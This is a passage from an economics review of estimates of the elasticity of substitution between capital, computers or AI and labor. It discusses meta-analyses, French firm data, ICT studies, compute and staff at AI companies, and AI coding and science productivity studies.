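Meta-analyses combine published estimates statistically. The largest, *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022), covers 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. Their average is 0.9 when each study counts equally. About 21 percent of the estimates are above one, and 4 percent are negative.

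Gechert and colleagues argue that selective publication inflates this average. A negative σ makes little economic sense, so a researcher who finds one will reasonably suspect a mistake and try another method. But an estimate that is too high by the same amount may look plausible and be published. The published errors are therefore mostly overestimates, and the problem is worst for imprecise studies, which produce the largest errors.

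Selection of this kind leaves a trace. Without it, imprecise estimates should scatter evenly around the same average as precise ones. Gechert and colleagues therefore fitted the line

estimate = σ₀ + γ × standard error,

where the standard error measures an estimate's imprecision. They found a γ of 0.88 and a σ₀ of 0.49. On this line, the average estimate is 0.58 among studies with a standard error of 0.1 and 0.93 among those with a standard error of 0.5. A perfectly precise study would find about 0.49. Four methods that do not assume a straight line gave values between 0.43 and 0.55.

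Gechert and colleagues then adjusted for research methods and reached a final figure of 0.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval that extends up to 0.6. Most of this second reduction comes from two choices. They prefer comparisons between industries to comparisons between countries, and they prefer studies that use the equation linking output per unit of capital to the rental price of capital to studies that use only the equation linking output per worker to wages.

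The correction to 0.5 is more convincing than the further step to 0.3. Estimates from the capital equation average 0.4, half the average from the labor equation. Wages and output per worker tend to rise together as technology improves, which can push the labor equation's estimate toward one. But random errors in the constructed rental price of capital push the capital equation's estimate toward zero. Preferring the capital equation may therefore replace an upward bias with a downward one.

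Gechert and colleagues acknowledge that "best practice" is subjective. In a 2019 version, *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function*, they attributed part of the high average to aggregated data. The later version refers instead to comparisons between countries. The final figure was 0.3 in both versions.

The correction for selective publication could also be wrong if imprecise studies find higher values because they measure something different. Comparisons between countries, for example, include shifts between plants and industries, which raise σ, and they may also be less precise. Gechert and colleagues recorded 71 characteristics of the studies to account for such differences, and still found strong selection after controlling for them.

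Their average also combines estimates for plants, industries and whole countries, which should differ even if every study is correct. If 0.3 is the elasticity within plants, then Oberfield and Raval's values for 1987 imply an industry elasticity of

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.56.

Much of the apparent conflict between 0.3 and higher aggregate estimates could therefore come from comparing different levels of the economy.

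### Why another review finds a higher value

Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, reviewed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies of the United States. They put the long-run σ for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87, and most of their estimates for separate industries do not differ significantly from the whole-economy estimate. Like Gechert and colleagues, they reject a σ of one.

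The two reviews differ partly because Knoblach and colleagues estimate the elasticity for one national economy, while Gechert and colleagues combine more than 100 countries and several levels of aggregation. Selective publication is another likely reason, since Gechert and colleagues correct for it and write that no earlier study in this literature had addressed it. Their average after this correction is about 0.5, which is within Knoblach and colleagues' range, and it falls below that range only when they also adjust for methods.

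The reviews also disagree about how much assumptions about technical change affect the estimates. Knoblach and colleagues conclude that these assumptions are the main reason estimates differ, while Gechert and colleagues find that they have little systematic effect. The reviews may disagree because they cover different mixes of studies. Estimates of σ from a single country's history depend heavily on the assumed path of technology, as Antràs showed for the United States. The assumption should matter less when a study compares many industries or towns at one date.

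Knoblach and colleagues' range is wide for a review of more than 2,000 estimates. A 2016 version, *The Elasticity of Factor Substitution Between Capital and Labor*, used 738 estimates and a "best practice" specification and found a narrower range of 0.6 to 0.7. More estimates do not necessarily narrow the range, because many studies share the same untestable assumptions about technical change. A review can show that these assumptions affect the results, but not which of them is correct.

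### What would have to be wrong for σ to have been above one

For manufacturing, the aggregation formula shows how large the errors would have to be. In the table, one number changes at a time while the other two stay at their 1987 averages.

| Quantity | Estimate for 1987 | Value needed for an industry σ of one |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity within plants (σ) | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Differences in capital use (χ) | 0.10 | 0.23 |
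| Response of plant size to costs (in place of ε) | 2.9 | 6.1 |

Each of these would be a large error. Even Raval's highest estimate from plants of the same firm, 0.66, would give an industry σ of only 0.88. Differences between plants would also have to be far greater than they are. Oberfield and Raval (2020) calculate in *Web Appendix for Micro Data and Macro Technology* that a χ of 0.2 would require plants near the top of the range to spend 20 times as much on capital, relative to labor, as plants near the bottom. The actual ratio in the typical industry was about 6. Several moderate errors in the same direction could still bring σ close to one.

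The evidence for services is much weaker, because the United States has no comparable plant-level data on capital and labor outside manufacturing. Oberfield and Raval therefore combined an estimate for manufacturing with published estimates for services, which come from national data and depend on assumptions about technical change. They found a σ of 0.62 or 0.76 for the whole economy, depending on which services estimate they used. Manufacturing has a weight of about a quarter in this calculation. If σ is 0.7 in manufacturing, the economy's σ would exceed one only if σ in services were above 1.1, which plant-level research cannot rule out.

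A less careful method can easily produce an estimate above one from manufacturing data. Oberfield and Raval obtained a σ of 1.91 when they assumed that technical change had no bias between 1970 and 2010, because labor's share had fallen while wages rose relative to the cost of capital. When they allowed a constant bias, the estimate fell to 0.56, with a wide margin of error.

They also combined all the plants in each commuting zone before comparing zones. This gave values of σ between 1.08 and 1.62 when every zone counted equally, but zero or less when larger zones counted more. A negative σ makes no sense here. Differences in industry between zones probably caused these results, since comparisons within narrow industries gave 0.45 to 0.70 with either weighting.

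The contrary evidence from Joachim Hubmer is harder to dismiss. Equipment has become cheaper relative to buildings, so the cost of capital has fallen more in industries that mainly use equipment. Hubmer found that capital's share of income also rose more in those industries, and concluded that the average industry's σ is above one. Grossman and Oberfield object that his conclusion follows only if equipment and buildings substitute for labor in the same way. If equipment replaces unskilled workers but makes skilled ones more useful, for example, we can infer little from the pattern about substitution between capital and labor as a whole.

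The reviews offer little support for a past σ above one. Gechert and colleagues found that researchers tended to hide low estimates, which pushes the average up. Even without a correction for this, their average is slightly below one. A σ between 0.5 and 0.8 fits most of these findings, and the evidence for a value below one is much stronger for manufacturing than for the whole economy.

All these methods measure substitution with the machines available at the time. In any given year, plants in high-wage and low-wage towns could buy much the same equipment, so comparing them shows how firms chose among existing machines, not what they would do if machines could perform new tasks. Oberfield and Raval also consider inventors who develop different technologies in response to higher wages. In their model, if σ starts below one, this response moves it closer to one but never above it. The result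 does not cover an AI that arrives for reasons other than higher wages and can do work that only people could do before.

Automation may already have changed manufacturing a great deal while σ stayed low. Labor's share of income in US manufacturing fell from about 73 percent in 1970 to 55 percent in 2011. With σ below one, rising wages should have increased that share slightly. Oberfield and Raval therefore attribute a fall of 20 percentage points by 2010 to factors other than wages that reduced the demand for labor relative to capital, including automation, offshoring and higher markups. If σ had been 2, these factors would account for only 7 points.

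## Estimates for computers, software and other information capital

Computers and software account for only a small part of capital income, so we can learn little about them from estimates for all capital. Some economists have therefore estimated σ for information technology (IT) separately, with conflicting results. In French firms, IT and the other inputs are strong gross complements, with a σ of about 0.3. Studies using national data find a σ between IT and labor of 1.1 to 1.9.

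### IT in French firms

Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard's *Information Technology and Returns to Scale* (2024) uses tax returns and investment surveys of French firms up to 2007. One input in its model combines software and hardware, and the other combines labor with all other capital. These closely match the two inputs in Nordhaus's model.

Like Raval, they compared towns with different wages. They assumed that software costs the same across France and used only the wage differences they could trace to the national growth of each town's industries. Where this growth made software 10 percent cheaper relative to labor, firms used about 5.7 percent more software per worker. This implies a σ of 0.57, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.23 to 0.90.

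The main estimates combine this comparison with other equations from the model and put σ at 0.28 for all industries and 0.13 for manufacturing. Estimates ranged from 0.11 to 0.30 across three variants, one that made software and hardware gross complements, one that counted technical staff as part of IT, and one that included materials. In separate estimates for 22 industries, σ was never above one, and the median was 0.13.

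If these numbers held for the whole economy, computing could add very little to growth. With a starting share of 5 percent of income and a σ of 0.28, the ceiling formula for Nordhaus's model implies that unlimited free IT would raise output by about 2 percent.

Larger French firms also use more IT relative to their other inputs. In the model, a firm's ratio of IT to other inputs is proportional to

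W^(−σ) · Y^(ε(1 − σ)),

where W is the price of IT relative to other inputs, Y is the firm's output, and ε measures how strongly the need for IT grows with size. The estimate of ε is 0.43. At the same prices, a firm with twice the output therefore uses about 24 percent more IT relative to other inputs. In a 2020 version of the paper, Lashkari and colleagues explain this by organizational limits. A large firm is harder to run than a small one, and IT helps it to cope.

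IT's share of a firm's spending can rise because the firm is growing, so a rising share in fast-growing firms doesn't prove that σ is above one. If IT gets 10 percent cheaper each year, the ratio of IT spending to other spending falls by about 7 percent a year in a firm of constant size. The firm would have to grow by about 28 percent a year to keep the ratio constant.

Cheaper IT also favors large firms, because it weakens the limits on their size. Lashkari and colleagues calculate that falling IT prices can explain much of the change in market concentration in France and much of the shift in the composition of the labor share. Computers can therefore move business toward firms that pay a smaller share of their income in wages, even if computers are poor substitutes for workers inside each firm.

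The σ for the whole economy could be higher than 0.28, because customers may switch to firms that use more IT. Lashkari and colleagues derive an aggregation formula much like the one Oberfield and Raval use for factories. If IT makes up 5 percent of costs on average and customers respond as strongly as in US manufacturing, σ would reach one only if firms differed enormously in the share of their budgets they spend on IT. For example, firms with a sixth of all costs would have to spend 31 percent of their budgets on IT, and all other firms would have to spend nothing on it. But the sample leaves out finance, which relies heavily on IT.

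A bigger problem is how the model treats new uses for computers. It gives each firm its own IT efficiency, which can change every year. If a firm replaces its clerks with new accounting software, the model counts this as a change in IT efficiency rather than as substitution. The estimate of 0.28 therefore measures how firms respond to prices when their programs and methods stay the same, and it leaves out much of what people usually mean by computers replacing workers.

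### Routine and non-routine work

Computers replace some kinds of work more easily than others. In *On the Welfare Implications of Automation*, Eden and Gaggl (2017) divided US workers into routine occupations (including sales, office work, factory production, transport, construction and repair) and non-routine occupations (including management, professional work and personal services). They also measured income from information and communication technology (ICT) separately from income from other capital.

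| Share of US income | 1967 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| ICT capital | 1.2% | 4.1% |
| Routine labor | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| Non-routine labor | 25.8% | 36.4% |
| Other capital | 35.8% | 38.9% |

Eden and Gaggl fitted a nested CES function to these trends. It first combines ICT with non-routine labor, then adds routine labor, and finally adds other capital with an elasticity of one. For each 1 percent that ICT grew relative to non-routine labor, its relative income rose by about 0.3 percent, which gives a σ of 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43. For ICT and routine labor, σ rises from 2.1 in 1950 to 3.3 in 2013. The function's parameters are constant, so this increase comes only from the changing mix of inputs.

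In these estimates, σ is above one for both routine and non-routine work, so computers substitute for both. Non-routine work is the weaker substitute, although it is sometimes called complementary to computers.

The size of the gap between these estimates depends on how σ is defined. In *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, Grossman and Oberfield note that with more than two inputs, the elasticity between any two depends on what else stays constant. Eden and Gaggl's figure of 3.3 applies when firms can hire non-routine workers at a constant wage as computing grows. If the amount of non-routine work stays fixed instead, the same production function gives about 1.6. In *Information Technology Substitution Revisited*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2015) warn that the Allen elasticity, which most studies of IT use, is misleading with three or more inputs. They recommend the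 Morishima elasticity instead.

The result for routine work also rests on a doubtful assumption. Between 1967 and 2013, non-routine workers became more numerous and better paid relative to routine workers. A CES function with constant parameters cannot produce this pattern, because when one type of labor becomes relatively more abundant, its relative pay should fall. Eden and Gaggl therefore assumed that workers move freely between the two kinds of job and that differences in pay reflect ability. Under these assumptions, they estimate that σ between routine and non-routine labor is about 8, which they consider unrealistically high. They cite one study that found 0.9 for similar categories of work and another that found 0.34.

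When they set this elasticity to one-third, cheaper ICT raised routine workers' share of income and lowered that of non-routine workers. The decline of routine work then needed another cause, such as offshoring or automation that ICT prices do not capture. The data are therefore consistent with computers replacing routine work especially easily, but do not show that they do.

The estimate of 1.43 for ICT and non-routine labor avoids this problem but relies on the assumption that people found no new uses for computers. In the CES function, a new use raises the weight on ICT. Between 1967 and 2013, the ratio of ICT income to non-routine income grew by about 1.9 percent a year. If new uses alone had raised the relative weight on ICT by the same 1.9 percent a year, σ would be exactly one.

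Even with σ above one, computers add only modestly to growth in the model. In the simulation, falling ICT prices and faster depreciation raised output by about 14 percent between 1950 and 2013. In the official data that Eden and Gaggl used, the price of ICT relative to output fell by only about 3 percent a year, compared with 10 percent in Nordhaus's example. Industrial robots are also mostly classified as ordinary machinery in these data, with only their software counted as ICT.

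### Skilled and unskilled workers

Older research divides workers by skill. Under capital–skill complementarity, more capital raises the productivity of skilled workers relative to that of unskilled workers. In 2000, Per Krusell, Lee Ohanian, José-Víctor Ríos-Rull and Giovanni Violante studied this effect as an explanation for the growing pay gap between graduates and other workers. They separated equipment from buildings, and Eden and Gaggl based their own nested function on this work.

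Equipment is a much broader category than information capital, since it also includes trucks and machine tools. An elasticity for equipment therefore has the same weakness as one for all capital, though to a lesser degree. ICT lowers labor's overall share of income in Eden and Gaggl's model, but they report that Krusell and colleagues found no effect of capital on that share.

Capital–skill complementarity can also distort estimates that count only hours of work. Suppose cheaper computers encourage people to study longer, and education makes computers more productive. Capital's share of income then rises more than it would if workers' skills had stayed the same. An economist who ignores education would attribute the extra rise to substitution and overestimate σ.

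### Comparisons between countries

*Capital Composition and the Declining Labor Share* (Eden and Gaggl, 2019) reinterprets the evidence behind Karabarbounis and Neiman's aggregate σ of 1.25. That evidence was that labor's share of income had fallen more in countries where the prices of investment goods fell faster. Eden and Gaggl point out that nearly all of the fall in investment prices came from ICT, and that the international price data use US prices for ICT in every country. So investment prices fell faster in some countries mainly because those countries spent more of their investment on ICT.

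On this reading, the comparison is better evidence about ICT than about capital in general. Eden and Gaggl built a model for about 40 high-income countries that reproduces the relationship and gives a σ of about 1.3 between ICT and labor. The result barely changes whether they set the aggregate capital–labor elasticity at 0.6 or 1.3, because ICT is a small part of the capital stock. In the model, cheaper ICT explains about 40 percent of the fall in labor's share in the United States from 1992 to 2012, and just over a quarter worldwide.

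The statistical basis for the 1.3 estimate is weak. When Eden and Gaggl separated the ICT part of investment prices from the rest, the effect on labor's share was 0.44 with a standard error of 0.43, so it could easily be zero. Countries that invest heavily in ICT may also differ in other ways that reduce labor's share, such as the growth of very large firms.

Jerbashian estimated a separate production function for each of his five countries. He combined ICT with intellectual property, such as research and development, because firms use them together. He then estimated σ between this bundle and labor, and σ between those two combined and traditional capital, such as buildings, vehicles and machinery.

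| Country | σ, information and intellectual-property capital against labor | The same, allowing for markups | σ, traditional capital against the other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.76 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| Britain | 1.30 | 2.11 | 0.59 |
| Japan | 1.29 | 1.20 | 0.74 |
| Germany | 1.12 | 1.36 | 0.69 |
| Spain | 1.94 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

The values in the first two columns are all above one, and those in the last column are all below one. Unlike Eden and Gaggl, Jerbashian allowed for biased technical change. But the ranking of countries changes almost completely when he allows for markups, with Spain going from the highest value to the lowest.

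Jerbashian's estimates of technical change are also hard to believe. They imply that ICT capital in the United States became about 50 percent more effective every year, on top of the quality improvements already captured in price statistics. In the version with markups, the improvement is sixfold every year. The estimates also imply that intellectual property became less effective in every country, by about 24 percent a year in Britain. Jerbashian writes that these negative rates need further investigation. With fewer than 25 years of data per country, the method probably cannot reliably separate substitution from technical change.

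### Software, research and the labor share

In a 2020 paper, Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng attribute the fall in the US labor share to the growing income of intellectual property and to the way statisticians count that income, according to Jerbashian. Research and development accounts for the fall before 1980, and software for the fall since then. Jerbashian's own data partly support this, since capital's share of US income outside intellectual property has been almost flat.

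A change in accounting can lower labor's measured share of income. Suppose an economy pays 65 in wages and 35 to owners of capital, and firms also spend 5 on software that statisticians treat as a running cost. If statisticians start counting the software as investment, measured output rises to 105 and labor's share falls from 65 to 62 percent, even though no capital has replaced labor. Such a change affects studies that count research and software as capital, as Jerbashian's does. A falling labor share in those data need not mean that σ is above one.

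Eden and Gaggl link about half of the decline in labor's share of US income to information capital. Between 1950 and 2013, labor's share fell by 6.5 percentage points, while the share going to information and communications technology (ICT) rose by 3.5 points. They attribute the rest of the decline mainly to housing and other buildings after 2001.

### Why the estimates disagree

| Study | Data | Inputs compared | σ | Above or below one |
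|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lashkari and colleagues | French firms up to 2007 | IT against all other inputs | 0.28; 0.13 in manufacturing | Below |
| Eden and Gaggl (2017) | US trends, 1967–2013 | ICT against non-routine labor | 1.43 | Above |
| Eden and Gaggl (2017) | The same | ICT against routine labor | 2.1 in 1950, 3.3 in 2013 | Above |
| Eden and Gaggl (2019) | About 40 high-income countries | ICT against all labor | 1.3 | Above |
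| Jerbashian | Five countries, late 1990s to 2018 or 2019 | ICT and intellectual property against labor | 1.1 to 1.9 | Above |
| Jerbashian | The same | Traditional capital against labor and information capital combined | 0.6 to 0.8 | Below |

The French estimate differs from the others largely because it treats new uses for computers differently. Eden and Gaggl assume that there were no new uses, so their σ includes everything that raised ICT's share of income. Lashkari and colleagues count new uses as changes in each firm's IT efficiency, so their σ excludes the effect of those uses.

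Eden and Gaggl's estimates imply that the amount of ICT per unit of non-routine labor in the United States grew by about 6.4 percent a year from 1967 to 2013. For each value of σ, the next table shows how much ICT's relative weight would have had to rise each year to match the observed growth in ICT's relative income.

| σ between ICT and non-routine labor | Yearly rise in ICT's weight needed to fit US history |
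|---|---|
| 0.28 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 1.9% |
| 1.43 | 0% |

If σ were 0.28, new uses would have had to raise the weight on ICT almost 5,000-fold in 46 years, which is hard to believe. If σ were 0.9, they would have had to slightly more than triple it, which seems quite possible because computers spread from accounting departments to almost every workplace during that period. Past σ for the whole economy was therefore probably well above the French firm-level figure, but we cannot tell from these trends whether it was above one.

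### When the easily replaced work runs out

A production function can have a σ above one today and below one later without any change in its parameters. Suppose information capital and routine labor produce routine services with an elasticity of substitution of 2, and the economy combines those services with all other inputs, including non-routine labor, with an elasticity of 0.5. The second value is lower than any of Eden and Gaggl's estimates for ICT, so this example describes a hypothetical case in which non-routine work is a gross complement to computing.

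Let S be the share of national income that routine services earn, and m the part of it that goes to information capital. If the quantities of all other inputs stay fixed, σ between information capital and everything else is given by

1/σ = (1 − w)/2 + w/0.5, where w = m(1 − S)/(1 − mS).

The weight w rises toward one as computers take over routine services. In the US in 2013, information capital earned 4.1 percent of income and routine labor earned 20.7 percent. With these shares, S is 24.8 percent, m is about 17 percent and w is 0.13, so σ is 1.44.

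The table shows what happens as effective information capital grows and the other inputs do not.

| Information capital | Its share of income | σ against everything else | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial level | 4.1% | 1.44 | 1 |
| 10 times | 5.8% | 0.98 | 1.13 |
| 100 times | 3.4% | 0.68 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 times | 0.8% | 0.56 | 1.32 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0.5 | 1.33 |

At first, computing mostly replaces people in routine work, and its share of income rises. Once computing has grown roughly tenfold, computers do so much of that work that more computing mainly adds routine services, which the rest of the economy has little use for. Computing's share of income then falls, and output approaches a ceiling 33 percent above its starting level.

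An economist who fitted one constant σ to the first tenfold increase would get about 1.2. With this value, Nordhaus's model would predict explosive growth even though the economy is about to run into a bottleneck.

The ceiling is higher if routine workers can change jobs. If all of them moved to non-routine work and were as productive there as the people already doing it, non-routine labor would grow by 57 percent. Assuming an elasticity of one between that labor and other capital, the ceiling would rise to about 65 percent above initial output. Growth would still end unless the other inputs grew or improved, or computers became able to do non-routine work. If computers could do more kinds of work, S would rise, and σ could go back above one.

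### Which estimate corresponds to Nordhaus's σ

Only Lashkari and colleagues directly estimate the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two inputs in Nordhaus's model. But their σ applies to individual firms with given technology, while Nordhaus needs one for an entire economy over decades. Most of the other studies estimate substitution between information capital and labor alone, so their values must be converted before they can be used in his model.

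The method from the example also works for the production functions of Eden and Gaggl and of Jerbashian. Eden and Gaggl's 2017 function gives a σ of about 1.45 between ICT and everything else, using income shares for 2013 and holding the quantities of all other inputs fixed. Jerbashian's main US estimates give about 1.7 if information capital and intellectual property earn 5 to 10 percent of income. These values are close to the elasticities between information capital and labor because information capital is still a small part of the economy.

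Whether growth eventually becomes explosive depends more on how well the remaining inputs combine with abundant computing, and the studies differ on this. Eden and Gaggl's 2017 function has an elasticity of one between other capital and the combination of ICT and labor. If ICT kept improving and firms kept investing in both kinds of capital, growth would be explosive, as in Yango's function. But Eden and Gaggl assumed this elasticity, rather than estimating it, because other capital's share of income had been fairly stable. Their 2019 model fits the data equally well with values below or above one.

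In Jerbashian's estimates, this elasticity is below one, so buildings, vehicles and machinery become the bottleneck. Because firms can build more of them, they limit the growth rate of output rather than its level. Suppose traditional capital is worth three years of output, earns 30 percent of income and depreciates by 5 percent a year, and people invest 20 percent of output in it. Growth could then never exceed about 33 percent a year with the British elasticity of 0.59, or about 165 percent with the US elasticity of 0.73. Neither case is explosive in the strict sense, but both exceed the thresholds that Nordhaus and Davidson use.

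Therefore, no published value can be used as Nordhaus's σ. For computers and software up to about 2019, a range from slightly below one to about 1.5 fits the national data best. The lower part of the range applies if new uses for computers drove much of their spread. The range holds for small increases from today's mix of inputs, but larger increases could quickly move σ outside it, as the nested example shows.

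## Studies of AI itself: computing, researchers and workers

Earlier computers mostly took over calculation, record-keeping and other routine work. AI can also write programs, summarize papers and propose experiments, so it may replace people more readily. Economists have only a few direct estimates of this elasticity of substitution, which come from AI companies and software developers and range from about zero to 2.6. Other studies look at how much more work people finish when AI saves them time on one task.

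### Computing and staff at AI companies

AI research takes people to think of improvements and computing to test them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ between these two inputs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 yearly observations, which start in 2014 for DeepMind and later for the others, and end in 2024. They compared changes in each company's research computing per employee with changes in wages relative to the price of computing.

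When computing became 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, the companies used about 2.6 percent more of it per employee. The estimated σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. At that value, computing and researchers would be strong gross substitutes, perhaps because careful researchers can choose better experiments and run fewer of them.

Whitfill and Wu then measured computing instead by the number of full-size experiments a company can run, which is its research computing divided by the computing it uses to train its models. An idea that works in a small AI model may fail in a large one, so researchers may have to test it at close to the size of the company's best models, and each test needs more computing as those models grow. With this measure, the estimated σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in their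 economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that experiments and researchers are useful only in fixed proportions.

An invented example shows how one history can produce both answers. Suppose computing becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages. Meanwhile a company triples its staff and uses 1,000 times more computing, both for research and for training its models. Research computing per employee has risen 333-fold, which implies a σ of

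ln(333) / ln(10) = 2.5.

But the company can run only as many full-size experiments as before, so experiments per employee have fallen by two-thirds. Each one costs 100 times as much relative to wages, because it needs 1,000 times more computing at a tenth of the price. Now σ is

ln(3) / ln(100) = 0.24.

Which version is closer to the truth depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments, and the data are too poor to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments the same for every company and year, and they warn that the estimate for experiments "could be badly wrong". Their headcounts also include staff who do no research, and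 they pieced together many of the wages from job postings and salary websites.

Another weakness of the 2.58 estimate is that companies may have bought more computing because larger models turned out to work better, not because chips got cheaper. This would raise the weight on computing in the CES function and make the estimate of σ too high. In the example, a true σ of 0.5 would explain only a threefold rise in computing per employee, and the remaining factor of 105 would have to come from the discovery that larger models work better.

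Whitfill and Wu write that their results were similar in every check, but this was true only for full-size experiments, where the estimates ranged from −0.77 to 0.13. Their estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89 (standard error 0.10) when they calculated computing prices another way. With data only from 2020 onward, it was 1.49 (standard error 0.67), which is too imprecise to show whether the elasticity is above or below one.

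These differences matter for AI research. Suppose researchers' pay is 40 percent of research costs, and AI then supplies unlimited research labor while computing for experiments stays fixed. The ceiling formula from Nordhaus's model limits the increase in research effort to 19 percent at σ = 0.25 but about 100-fold at σ = 0.9.

A low σ here would not mean that people remain essential. In Whitfill and Wu's model, AI systems can do all the thinking, but computing runs short. This shortage would hold back an explosion driven by better software alone, but companies can also buy more chips. Computing is itself information capital, so even a σ of zero between experiments and researchers would not be evidence that information capital and Nordhaus's conventional input are gross complements.

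### From written code to released software

Software development shows more directly what happens when AI takes over part of a job. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. A same-year comparison would have been less reliable because many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately.

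The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, interactive agents write and edit code under supervision, and autonomous agents complete whole tasks alone. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by about 40 percent. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding autonomous agents to 180 percent. But developers worked on only 50 percent more projects and released only 30 percent more finished software.

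Developers might adopt a new tool just when they are about to work harder anyway. Demirer and colleagues tested for this with two products that contain no AI. Commits did not rise lastingly among developers who bought a GitHub subscription without AI features, and rose 23 percent among those who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Developers' plans to work harder can therefore explain only a small part of the effect of AI agents.

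To estimate σ, Demirer and colleagues treated software production as a chain of six stages. At each stage, developers combine the previous stage's output with their own effort. Holding that effort fixed, they used the CES formula to calculate how much of a gain at one stage reaches the next. This amount depends on σ and on θ, the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the previous stage's output rises by 1 percent. They used only the results for autocomplete, which helps only with the first stage. The best fit was a θ of 0.75 and a σ of 0.25.

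The table compares their measurements with the formula's predictions. The two columns for σ = 1 use other values of θ, chosen to match the rise in releases. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues review before adding it to the product.

| Stage | Measured rise with autocomplete | Predicted, σ = 0.25 | Predicted, σ = 1 | Predicted, σ = 1, if two-thirds of the extra lines are padding |
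|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 228% | 228% | 76% |
| Files | 51% | 54% | 105% | 49% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 55% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 30% | 21% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 17% | 15% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 10% | 10% |

A σ of one can explain the small rise in releases as well as a σ of 0.25, but it predicts twice the measured rise in files. The low estimate therefore depends heavily on files having risen less than lines of code. If two-thirds of the extra lines added nothing useful, a σ of one would fit nearly as well as 0.25 does now. Demirer and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by pointing out that developers accept or reject each autocomplete suggestion. That makes so much padding unlikely but doesn't rule it out, since a developer may accept a long-winded suggestion that works. Demirer and colleagues describe the exercise as suggestive, not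 as a measurement of the true production function.

With their values, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9 percent, but interactive agents raised them by 20 percent. If σ is 0.25, the agents must also have helped at later stages, for example by summarizing changes for reviewers. Demirer and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the agents' large effects on files, commits and pull requests, and expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes on more of the stages.

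People don't necessarily use more software when more is produced. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than 10 ratings rose from 79 to 86 percent. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. People also have limited time for apps, and better programming tools don't increase it.

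AI's share of code is an even less reliable guide to output. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States but raised developers' quarterly contributions by only 3.6 percent. Much of the AI's code presumably replaced code that people would have written.

### A company that automated its reviews

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. They succeeded in the tenth month. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

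He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to developers' own use of AI, after comparing them with coworkers in the same months. The rest of the doubling reflects changes across the company, which may include further effects of AI. The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. They worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

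Reviewers became the bottleneck. The company's pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many. The company responded mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent.

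An economist could easily misread σ in this case. Code and reviews may be strong gross complements, yet the number of merged changes doubled because machines also took over part of the reviewing. Someone who fitted a CES function to code and human review would mistake this widening of the range of tasks machines can do for evidence that code can replace reviews.

Developers did not undo more changes than before, so quality did not obviously suffer, though this is a crude test. The study by He and colleagues also did not measure what the extra code was worth to customers. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code collections started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12 percent in older ones.

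### Scientists and untested hypotheses

The evidence from science is weaker because it relies mostly on what scientists say about their own work. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combines a survey of 637 American and British scientists with data from 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, which they mostly spent on more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to check AI's output.

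A growing backlog means that scientists are finding ideas faster than they can test them. The backlog does not give a value for σ, because Codreanu and colleagues did not measure how many discoveries resulted. If AI also helps scientists pick the most promising hypotheses, they could make more discoveries with the same number of experiments, even as the backlog grew. Thinking would then partly replace testing, as in Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58 for σ.

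Other reports describe testing as the slow step. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall (2026) notes that AI helps scientists less in the laboratory than elsewhere. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for governments and science funders.

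Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. After about a third of requests, scientists asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its answer, and they did so more often when a request required more expertise. This share probably understates how much checking scientists did, because the study covered only their ChatGPT messages.

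### Bottlenecks and slow adjustment

When a large gain in one task comes with only a small gain in finished work, the reason may be that people have not yet rearranged their work. The difference therefore does not prove that σ between the tasks will keep output low.

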